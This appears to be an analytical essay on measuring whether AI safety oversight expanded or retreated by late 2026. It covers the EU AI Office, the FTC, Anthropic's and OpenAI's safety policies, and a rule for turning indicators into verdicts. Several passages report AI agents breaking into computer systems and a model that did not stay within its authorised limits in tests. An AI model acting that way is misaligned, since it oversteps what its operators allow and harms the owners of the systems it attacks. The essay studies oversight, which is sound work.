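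The estimate that more than 150 people are needed has the weakest source. Dagens PS attributes the figure of about 35 to an AI researcher it calls Théophile Touzet, probably a mistake for Chloé Touzet, and then gives the higher figure without saying whose it is. The higher figure seems to refer to the people supervising the most capable models. If so, it should be compared with the 35, which is less than a quarter of it, because comparing it with the office's total of 145 would wrongly suggest that the office was nearly fully staffed. Christoph cites a similar figure from Pour Demain, a group that wants fuller enforcement and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

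The EU AI Office has grown by about 71% since early 2025, from the roughly 85 staff reported by the European Business Review to 145, so the total gives no sign of retreat. Technical staff are harder to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface, who said that few AI experts are European nationals and that many of those leave for better pay in the United States or choose other European cities over Brussels.

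### Is a slow start normal?

The AI Office had announced a gradual approach before its powers began. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office called informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and said it would use its formal powers where talks were not enough.

There are good reasons to start this way. A regulator needs documents before it can tell whether a company broke a rule, and the Act allows evaluations when the information gathered is insufficient. The rules are also untested, and legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, perhaps because they happened during testing. If the Commission rushed a decision and lost in court, it could weaken its position in later cases. A small team may also win more changes through talks than through one long lawsuit.

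Touzet argues that the first three to six months of enforcement will probably "set the tone for years". Developers are deciding now how much to spend on compliance, and they will watch what happens to those that spend little. Christoph makes a similar argument from the DSA, under which the Commission fined nobody in the first year. Platforms still took the law more seriously once the Commission opened investigations. Developers have also had time to prepare, because their duties began a year before the August date when the Commission could start enforcing them.

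The GDPR record gives some support to each side. Ireland was slow to enforce the law at first but later imposed very large fines, so a slow start doesn't have to be permanent. But WhatsApp users waited more than three years for a decision, and a delay like that does more harm in AI, where several generations of models could be released and replaced in the meantime.

The disagreement is smaller if "early action" means investigations rather than fines, because a regulator can open a case within months and still take two years to decide it carefully. By this measure the AI Office began quickly, sending its first requests after 22 days, compared with seven weeks for the first request to X under the DSA. It has since fallen slightly behind, because by 4 December it had gone longer without opening a case than the Commission took to open one against X. Touzet's six months end on 2 February 2027.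 An evaluation or a formal investigation before then would be evidence against the fear that the office will only ask questions.

Political pressure could also explain a slow start. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. If the Commission held back for that reason, its published record might look the same as a careful regulator's. A useful check is whether the Commission treats European developers more strictly than American ones for similar breaches.

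### The FTC's cancelled order and new inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938, and it mostly uses that same law for AI. When its treatment of AI companies changes but the law doesn't, the likely cause is a decision by the agency or pressure from the White House, rather than inexperience.

The clearest example of the FTC setting aside an AI order is its case against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce detailed product reviews from a few words. In 2024 the FTC argued that customers could use these reviews to deceive shoppers, and it barred the company from selling any review-writing service. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to look for earlier orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC reopened the Rytr order and set it aside on 22 December 2025.

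Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman in January 2025, had voted against the Rytr case in 2024. The reversal matched his earlier view as well as the president's instructions. It is still a retreat from the position in December 2024, because a binding order no longer applies.

The FTC continued to pursue some AI cases. In February 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and in April it accused Workado of exaggerating how well its software detected AI-written text. Both cases were about what a company claimed for its own product, while the Rytr case was about what customers might do with the product. So the agency seems to have withdrawn from one kind of case. A full count would require checking every AI order in the FTC's records for later changes.

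The 2026 inquiry goes in the other direction. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) gives the dates:

- 30 September: the inquiry becomes public. It covers the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that both companies used to analyse incidents.
- 14 October: the FTC sends OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, each more than 50 pages long.
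- 26 October: the FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesman says that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

As of early November, the FTC had taken no formal action against either company. Reuters, as cited by Infobae, called the inquiry the first official US law enforcement action on out-of-control AI agents. Ferguson said in September that companies must answer for harm their chatbots do. He added that the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, which could make it easier to hold the companies responsible.

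In the Rytr decision, the FTC gave up an order about fake reviews. Its inquiry is about agents that break into computer systems, and it has not yet required any company to change anything. Because the two concern different problems, the inquiry can't cancel out the Rytr decision, and an observer should record less enforcement in one area and the start of activity in another.

Officials can also use enforcement to punish companies they dislike, so more enforcement is not always better. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing documents that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. That is the company's own view, and the FTC says it has questioned other companies too. To check whether the scrutiny is disproportionate, an observer would need to compare what the agency demands from each company with the seriousness of that company's incidents.

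### When no fines begin to mean something

Even an active regulator will usually have imposed no large fines in the first year, so their absence then is little evidence of weak enforcement. It becomes stronger evidence each year, because an active regulator is less and less likely to have gone that long without imposing one.

Suppose an active regulator has a 10% chance of imposing a large fine within one year and an 80% chance within three, while a passive one has chances of 2% and 20%. An observer who at first thinks the two kinds are equally likely can update that view as time passes.

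| Time without a large fine | Chance of this if active | Chance of this if passive | Probability that the regulator is passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 90% | 98% | 52% |
| Three years | 20% | 80% | 80% |

These percentages are invented, but they fit the cases above, in which one large fine came within a year and the other two took 27 and 39 months. A year without a fine barely changes the observer's view, while three years without one change it a lot.

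The calculation assumes that there were breaches to punish. If companies obeyed the rules, even an active regulator would have no reason to fine them. The absence of fines is therefore stronger evidence of weak enforcement when somebody has documented a breach, the regulator knows about it and no case follows. The answers to the AI Office's November questions should help establish whether the incidents broke the Act. If they did, and by August 2027 the Commission has neither opened a case nor explained why not, that would be better evidence of weak enforcement than the number of fines.

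## Applying the checks to companies' own safety policies

An AI company can avoid a difficult case by rewriting its own safety policy shortly before it would have to obey it. It doesn't need a legislature's approval, as the European Commission would to change the AI Act. Anyone checking whether a company followed its policy therefore also has to check whether the policy changed.

### Promises that begin with "if"

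Most of these policies rest on conditional promises. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company will put certain safeguards in place before going further, and will stop if it can't. Readers can judge how strong such a promise is by asking five questions.

- What triggers it, and could an outsider tell that a model had reached the trigger?
- Who decides whether the model has reached it?
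- What lets the company off?
- What does the company publish about the decision?
- Who can change the text, and do the old versions stay available?

Anthropic does well on the last question. It published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and keeps every version online with a list of changes. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management.

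The old versions matter because a company can turn a breach into compliance by changing the rule. According to Anthropic's log (2026), the company finished one round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. Its next policy allowed six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and said it extended the deadline because the shorter one led to rushed tests. But someone who checked later tests only against the new policy wouldn't have noticed that the company had doubled the time allowed.

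The same log shows how much depends on who decides whether a threshold has been reached. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

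In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 (2026) took effect on 24 February without that general promise. The table classifies each of the main changes. "ASL-3" is the set of protections Anthropic has used since May 2025, mainly to stop people with basic scientific training from making chemical or biological weapons with Claude's help.

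| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping if safeguards are inadequate | A general promise, with an exception in a footnote | A promise to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | Retreat |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do | Continuity |
| Security against theft by states | Required once AI could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry | Retreat |
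| A written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Required once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Recommended for the whole industry | Retreat |
| Goals for future safeguards | No public roadmap | A public roadmap of non-binding goals | Addition |
| Reports on risk | Summaries when a model came out | A full report every three to six months, covering some internal models too | Addition |
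| Outside review of the risk findings | Experts' advice, with no public review | Required for a "highly capable" model if the company redacts much of the report | Addition, not yet triggered in February |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered | Dropped |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | A separate category | Addition |

The first row needs the most explanation. Under version 3.0, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show strong safeguards that Anthropic can't yet match. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build such a model. If both rivals have strong safeguards, Anthropic has to match them or wait. If either rival is careless, neither promise applies and Anthropic may carry on, even though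 a race against careless rivals is the situation it says it wants to prepare for.

The old policy also had an exception. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle and that the new policy changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

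The change is therefore a retreat from both the full text of version 2.2 and the unconditional promise that many people thought Anthropic had made, but the retreat from the full text is smaller.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials haven't settled the question, partly because more powerful models come out before the trials end. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company can't meet the highest security standards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND called the strictest of them "currently not possible".

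The argument behind these is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models enough to have a similar effect. Williams and Freund describe the resulting perverse incentive, in which the people who decide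 whether a model has crossed a threshold have a reason not to declare it, because doing so could trigger a long pause.

Critics replied that a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the website LessWrong, one of them recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another objection there was that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected fundamental changes and had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

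Outside experts disagreed about the change, and some had mixed views themselves. Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports and roadmaps but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment calls for a halt, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later became more positive because they preferred openness about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the rewrite as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government, but also argues against stopping merely because the old policy required it.

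The record partly supports both sides. The old policy changed what Anthropic built. It led several departments to cooperate on filters against weapons-related requests, and Karnofsky doubts that the company would have achieved the same protection without it. The policy seems to have worked as a deadline for safeguards the company could afford. But Anthropic removed the general promise before it had ever forced an expensive pause, so nobody will now find out whether it would have done so.

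### Small revisions after the big one

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and some of these revisions went in opposite directions. By version 3.4, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. It also required Anthropic to acknowledge any redactions. But it guaranteed a fully unredacted report to only about 200 employees, while version 3.0 gave one to all staff with regular clearance.

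Anthropic also changed the trigger for its strictest duties. In February, a model met it by compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant faster progress overall, and that doubling researchers' productivity wasn't enough. In July, it added that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while every other source of progress slowed by half, overall progress would stay the same and the model would not meet the trigger. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to detect a runaway acceleration. Still, an outsider would find it hard to work out how fast AI would have progressed without AI.

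The April revision also brought pausing back into the text. Anthropic noted that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, and in version 3.4 it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. An observer can't record a breach of that statement, because a company can consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

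Both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some work a few months later, after the break-ins by their agents.

| Disclosed or reported | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, and cyber evaluations run by outside groups | Several weeks for the training |
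| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident of additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

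These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. They also went beyond the old promise in one respect, because version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks only as an ability to keep assessing and set no threshold that would have required a pause. A company that pauses by choice can respond to a danger it didn't foresee when it wrote its policy.

But a pause after an incident can't fully replace a promise made beforehand, because the incident has to happen and somebody has to notice it first. That may be acceptable when an agent breaks into a website and the company can repair the damage. It is much less acceptable for a biological weapon, where the first incident could kill many people, and Anthropic wrote its original policy mainly for dangers of that size.

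The conditions for restarting differ too. Under version 2.2, if a model in training became too capable, Anthropic had to wait until it had met a written security standard, while OpenAI's condition in September was its own confidence. Because the two companies slowed down within weeks of each other, neither lost much ground, so the pauses don't show what either would do if its main rival kept going.

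An observer should therefore record both that the promise to pause is weaker than in 2025 and that the companies' willingness to pause after an incident is better documented. The evidence of willingness would be stronger if a company stopped because of a test result before any harm had occurred. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, although it also followed a summer of incidents.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

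OpenAI's best-known safety promise was about resources, so an observer can treat it like a budget. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

News reports often shortened this to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which is a much larger amount. Suppose a company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise would cover 20 units over four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 units in that time, and the team's 20 units would be 1.3% of the total.

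OpenAI reportedly fell short even of the smaller amount. About half a dozen unnamed people told Fortune that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team's allocation never came close to 20% (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI closed the team that month, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its members to other research groups.

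Alignment research may have continued in those groups. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic in August 2024. In October 2024, OpenAI closed a separate team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI. A month earlier, it had set up a Mission Alignment team, which it disbanded in February 2026, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). That team dealt more with the company's purpose than with technical research, so it was only partly a successor.

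OpenAI still employs alignment researchers and publishes their work. It does not appear to have published how much computing power they have received since 2023. Measured against the promised baseline, the reported delivery fell short. For the years since, the observer should enter "unknown" and ask again in July 2027, when the four years end.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. The company rewrote it in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, and the changes were mixed.

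- Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk. OpenAI handles political manipulation through its usage rules instead, so this function moved to a weaker instrument.
- Two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical", replaced four. Only those two trigger safeguards, so this is mostly a simplification.
- A new clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has to announce the change publicly and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. This is a retreat in the text, whether or not OpenAI ever uses the clause.
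- The framework still tells the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI's clause can't be an example of that, because it came before the rewrite. Anthropic's footnote about competitors was older than OpenAI's clause.

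The rule on Critical models was first tested on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

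This sequence can be consistent with the framework, which allows development to continue once the safeguards exist. An observer needs to establish whether OpenAI wrote down the standard for Critical safeguards before deciding that Astra met it. A company that writes the standard afterwards can tailor it to the model it wants to release. Axios reported in August that OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, so an observer will need a saved copy of the 2025 text for any comparison.

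### Who has kept the Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such a framework in early 2026, including Anthropic. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also lists 12, all of them among the 20 signatories. The eight signatories missing from METR's list include Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Some of the 12 missed the deadline. xAI, for example, had only a draft in February 2025 and finished its framework that August.

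Publishing a document is the easiest part of the promise to keep. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They show that counting published frameworks is a poor way to judge their content, but a low score doesn't mean a company broke its promise, because the criteria are stricter than anything the companies signed in Seoul.

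Few people now mention that the signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic made a similar promise in version 2.2 of its policy, which it said helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments. In version 3.0, the company still has thresholds but no longer promises to stop in every case where its safeguards fall short. Anthropic could argue that the Seoul text lets each company define its own thresholds. Even so, a count of published frameworks lists Anthropic as compliant both before and after the change.

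## Combining the indicators into a verdict

Any single count can mislead an observer. The US centre appears to be growing if we count its testing agreements, which rose from two to five, but retreating if we count its published evaluations of American models, which fell from two to none. An observer needs a way to combine such counts, and should choose it before filling in the results.

### A rule for reaching a verdict

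The observer works through four steps for each function.

1. Write down the function, the baseline and the end date.
2. Mark every indicator as up, down, flat or unknown.
3. Strike out duplicates, so that one event doesn't count twice.
4. Apply the rule, and put a date on the verdict.

Under the proposed rule, a function counts as having grown or shrunk only if at least two independent indicators have moved the same way for a full budget year and none has moved the other way. This rule is new and is not an established standard.

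| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Expanded | At least two independent indicators rose and none fell |
| Narrowed | At least two fell and none rose, but some of the work goes on |
| Cut | The work stopped for a full budget year, or at least two indicators fell by half or more |
| Continued | Dated evidence shows that the work goes on, and no other verdict fits |
| Not knowable from public evidence | Too little recent evidence exists to choose between the others |

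Two indicators are independent if one can change without changing the other. A body's budget and its published reports are independent, but its headcount and payroll are not. Two newspapers that quote the same official count as one piece of evidence.

Small changes count as flat. A reasonable threshold for counting a change is 10% for money and staff, with money adjusted for inflation, and at least two for anything numbering fewer than ten. Observers could choose other thresholds, as long as they do so before seeing the figures. Using the full year reduces the risk of reading too much into a quiet spell. The US centre, for example, published no evaluations for nine months before September 2025, and then resumed.

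A change of name does not count as an indicator under this rule. A mandate counts as one indicator if it explicitly assigns or excludes work. A general legal duty is an exception, because the observer is measuring the official text itself. If legislators repeal, weaken or postpone such a duty, the text alone is enough for a verdict.

Sometimes the indicators for one function disagree because they concern different people or products. The observer should then split the function and give each part its own verdict.

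### Two bodies that kept their names

The rule should give the right answer in obvious cases, such as that of the Institute of Education Sciences, which runs education research and statistics for the US government. Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says* reports that Congress's auditors found 170 of the institute's 192 staff had left between January 2025 and January 2026. Its two research centres opened no new grant competitions for 17 months. The institute could have lost staff and still awarded grants, so these indicators are independent. Both fell by far more than half, so the verdict is "cut".

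The US cybersecurity agency CISA is a harder case. Nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the workforce, have left since President Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Members of Congress asked the same auditors to investigate because so little was known about the effect on the agency's work. When only a staff figure is available, the verdict on a particular function, such as warning organisations about ransomware, is "not knowable". Under the rule, the observer should still report the loss of staff but should not claim that the warnings declined, because nobody outside the agency has yet shown that.

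Neither body changed its name, so an observer who checked only renamed bodies would have missed both.

### Verdicts for Britain, the United States and the EU

The table applies the rule up to 4 December 2026. The British and American columns start from the level of work in 2024. The EU column starts from the timetable in the 2024 AI Act, because none of the Act's duties applied that year. Publishing has its own row because a body can test models without telling anyone the results. The reporting row also covers reports that developers make before anything goes wrong.

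| Function | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Continued | Not knowable since summer 2026 | None at either date |
| Publishing evaluations | Continued | American models: cut. Chinese models: expanded | None at either date |
| Research on loss of control | Continued | Not knowable | Not assessed |
| Work on bias and other social harms | Narrowed | Federal: not knowable. Colorado: narrowed | High-risk duties: narrowed. Ban on fake intimate images: expanded |
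| Standards | Continued | Continued | Continued, behind schedule |
| Reporting to authorities | No legal duty at either date | Federal reports on training: cut. State incident reports: expanded | Continued: duties on general-purpose models began on time |
| Enforcement | No frontier AI law to enforce | Continued | Continued |

The EU pays for research through separate programmes, which would need a count of their own, so one cell has no verdict.

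**British testing** doesn't yet qualify as "expanded", because the only clear rise is the team on criminal misuse that the institute gained in 2025. The institute's planned budget for the year ending 31 March 2027 is £60 million, 13% less than last year's final budget, but the October Budget promised it another £120 million. Neither the cut nor the promised increase has lasted a full budget year, so neither counts yet. Separately published evaluations rose from two in 2024 to three in 2026, which is within the margin for small numbers. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had confirmed on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of advanced models. If the extra money arrives in April 2027 and the institute uses it to test more models, the verdict could change to "expanded" a year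 later.

**British work on bias.** Two indicators fell. Peter Kyle's letter excluded bias from the institute's focus, and the one grant programme he named closed five weeks later. The verdict is "narrowed" rather than "cut" because the department's work on AI assurance may still deal with bias. Confidence is moderate because nobody seems to have counted how many bias studies the institute did before the letter.

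The evidence on American testing up to May 2026 leaned towards growth, with three new agreements and more than 40 completed evaluations. Later evidence is thin. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two unnamed sources who said that CAISI was still testing frontier models. WAM's October report mentioned that the British evaluations followed work with the US government, but it didn't name CAISI.

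There are also signs that the American centre has a smaller role. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The companies choose what to include, so this is weak evidence at best.

The funding evidence is inconclusive, because the centre's budget is flat only if one leaves out the government loan. Press reports have put the gap with Britain at both eightfold and almost sixfold, and the loan accounts for most of the difference. The current year's figure is also unknown. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), the bill that would fund the centre's parent department in fiscal 2027, was still a committee draft on 12 November.

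Changes of director don't count as an indicator either, although they may help to explain one. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Chris Fall's resignation in July left the centre to Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as head of NIST only three weeks earlier. That isn't a good sign, but the British institute also got an interim director, in September 2025, and went on publishing evaluations.

The cell for American reporting needs two entries because the states' incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, while the federal reports on training could have given officials warning beforehand.

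**American work on social harms.** The 2025 mandate no longer mentions individual rights, but an omission is too weak to count. The disappearance of censorship tests from the centre's evaluations of Chinese models is one clear fall, and the rule requires two. The verdict on Colorado is based on the text of its new law.

The Federal Trade Commission cancelled one order about fake reviews and opened an inquiry into rogue agents. These indicators point in opposite directions, so "continued" is the only verdict that fits American enforcement. It is the least informative entry in the table, and the details behind it matter more.

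### What an average would hide

Turning such a table into one score per government can hide changes that offset each other. Suppose "expanded" is worth +1, "continued" 0, "narrowed" −1 and "cut" −2. The EU has five verdicts, if the split cell counts as two. It scores −1 for the delayed high-risk duties, +1 for the new ban and 0 for each of the other three. Its average is zero, the same as if it had left the Act alone.

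But the delay and the ban affect different people, which a single number doesn't show. Weighting them wouldn't help much, because observers disagree about how many faulty hiring decisions are as harmful as one fake image.

An average score for the United States would also have to leave out the functions marked "not knowable" or count them as zero. Either way, readers couldn't tell from the score whether the government still tests new models, which is what most of them would want to know.

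### Running the table again from another baseline

The EU column changes considerably if the observer compares today's duties with those in force in 2024 instead of with the Act's timetable.

| EU function | Against the 2024 timetable | Against the duties in force in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Narrowed | No change: none applied then or now |
| Reporting on general-purpose models | Continued | Expanded |
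| Enforcement | Continued | Expanded |
| Ban on fake intimate images | Expanded | Expanded |

The right-hand column shows no retreat. A Commission official could use it to show that the EU has only ever added duties, and a campaigner could answer with the left-hand column. The timetable is the better baseline for judging whether legislators kept to their plan, while the duties in force are better for judging how much companies have to do today compared with two years ago. The verdict on the ban is the only one an observer can state without naming the baseline, because it is the same in both columns.

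The American verdict on publishing is also fragile because it depends on the start year. The verdict is "cut" if the comparison starts in 2024, but there is no change if it starts in 2025. The finding of a cut depends entirely on two reports from the last two months of 2024. The general rule for choosing a start date still gives 2024, so the verdict remains "cut", but with less confidence than the word alone suggests. The verdict on British testing is "continued" from either year.

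### Gaming, and whether anyone is safer

Some indicators are easy to manipulate. Signing an agreement takes far less work than testing a model thoroughly, so a government that wanted to look active could sign agreements instead. Requiring two independent indicators makes this harder if different people control them. For example, legislators set the appropriation, while the developer decides which testers to credit.

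One healthy indicator can mislead badly, even when nobody is trying to deceive. The Institute of Education Sciences must by law publish its annual report on American education by 1 June. The 2025 edition came out eleven months late, but the 2026 edition was on time. Anyone who checked only the 2026 deadline would have thought the institute had recovered, although its statistics centre had shrunk from 104 people to 12 by January 2026. Observers can also choose at random which evaluations raters will read closely, so that nobody can prepare only those.

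A more basic limitation is that budgets, staff and tests are inputs, and don't show whether anyone is safer. Extra money can buy poor tests, and existing methods often suit older systems. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a paper on evaluating AI agents, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check after making a huge mistake on the way. Doubling the number of such tests might add very little protection.

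An observer can get more direct evidence about safety by counting the weaknesses that testers found and developers fixed before release, or by checking whether officials used the test results. The US centre does poorly on the second measure. It seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the company took it offline in response to export controls, but Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Neither measure can show how many disasters testing has prevented, because disasters large enough to worry governments are rare with or without testing. Someone who thinks government testing is useless can therefore accept every verdict in the table, including "cut", without being alarmed.

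### Whether new names come before cuts

Budgets and laws change slowly. Ministers may decide to shrink an agency a year before the cuts appear in its accounts, and the rule then adds another year's delay. If governments tend to change the name first, critics may be right to react to the name change.

Four renamings could help show whether funding falls after a name change: the British institute in February 2025, the US centre in June 2025, the international network that December, and the US centre again in autumn 2026. The last is too recent to judge, and nobody appears to have published a budget for the network. Funding fell after one of the other two. In Britain, a lower budget took effect 14 months after the renaming, though the government has since promised to raise it. In the United States, the appropriation didn't change.

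Two cases can show almost nothing about how often cuts follow a renaming. The standard 95% confidence interval for one out of two runs from about 1% to 99%, so cuts could follow nearly every renaming or hardly any.

The order of events doesn't fit the theory neatly either. The gap in American evaluations of American models began six months before the centre lost "safety" from its name. At the Pentagon, the defence secretary ordered deep cuts to the weapons-testing office in May 2025, and the office kept its name throughout. The budget was the earlier warning there, because the office's reports didn't disappear from public view until about a year later. Military Times notes that the law requires the office to post them online.

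A fair test would start with a list of every testing body, renamed or not, and follow each for two years. Even then, the sample would be small. Suppose three of five renamed bodies suffered a cut, compared with one of five that kept their names. If names made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

Official texts may contain better warnings than a change in a body's name. In early June 2026, a White House memo on national security named the officials responsible for AI threats and left out the US centre, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, which also reported the order to stop publishing. This is a single example, and the warning came days ahead at most. Still, an observer can sensibly treat a new name or a missing mention as a reason to start the checks at once and save the body's web pages, though neither should affect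 the verdict.

### When something else caused the fall

A body can shrink after a renaming for reasons unrelated to the new name. The US centre's first director of 2026, Collin Burns, lasted four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. That hostility would have led to his removal whatever the centre was called. The losses at CISA and the Institute of Education Sciences also suggest that some departures from the centre could be part of wider cuts in the federal workforce.

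An observer can be confident that a function shrank without knowing why, so the verdicts describe what happened to the work and leave the cause open. To attribute a cut to a renaming, the observer would need more evidence, such as an internal document linking the two or a similar body that kept its name and was not cut.

### A model verdict

A published verdict should be short enough to quote whole, so that nobody passes on the word "cut" without its baseline. One for the US centre might read:

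> As of 4 December 2026, the US centre (CAISSI) had cut its published evaluations of American models from two in 2024 to none. Confidence in this finding is moderate, because the baseline is only two reports and a 2025 baseline would show no change. It is not possible to tell whether testing before release has changed since the summer. The number of testing agreements rose from two to five by May, and unnamed sources said in July that testing continued, but no public figure covers the months since. The centre's appropriation stayed at $10 million a year through fiscal 2026. Neither of its new names counts as evidence. A new evaluation of an American model, quarterly testing figures or a different appropriation for fiscal 2027 would be a reason to revisit the verdict.
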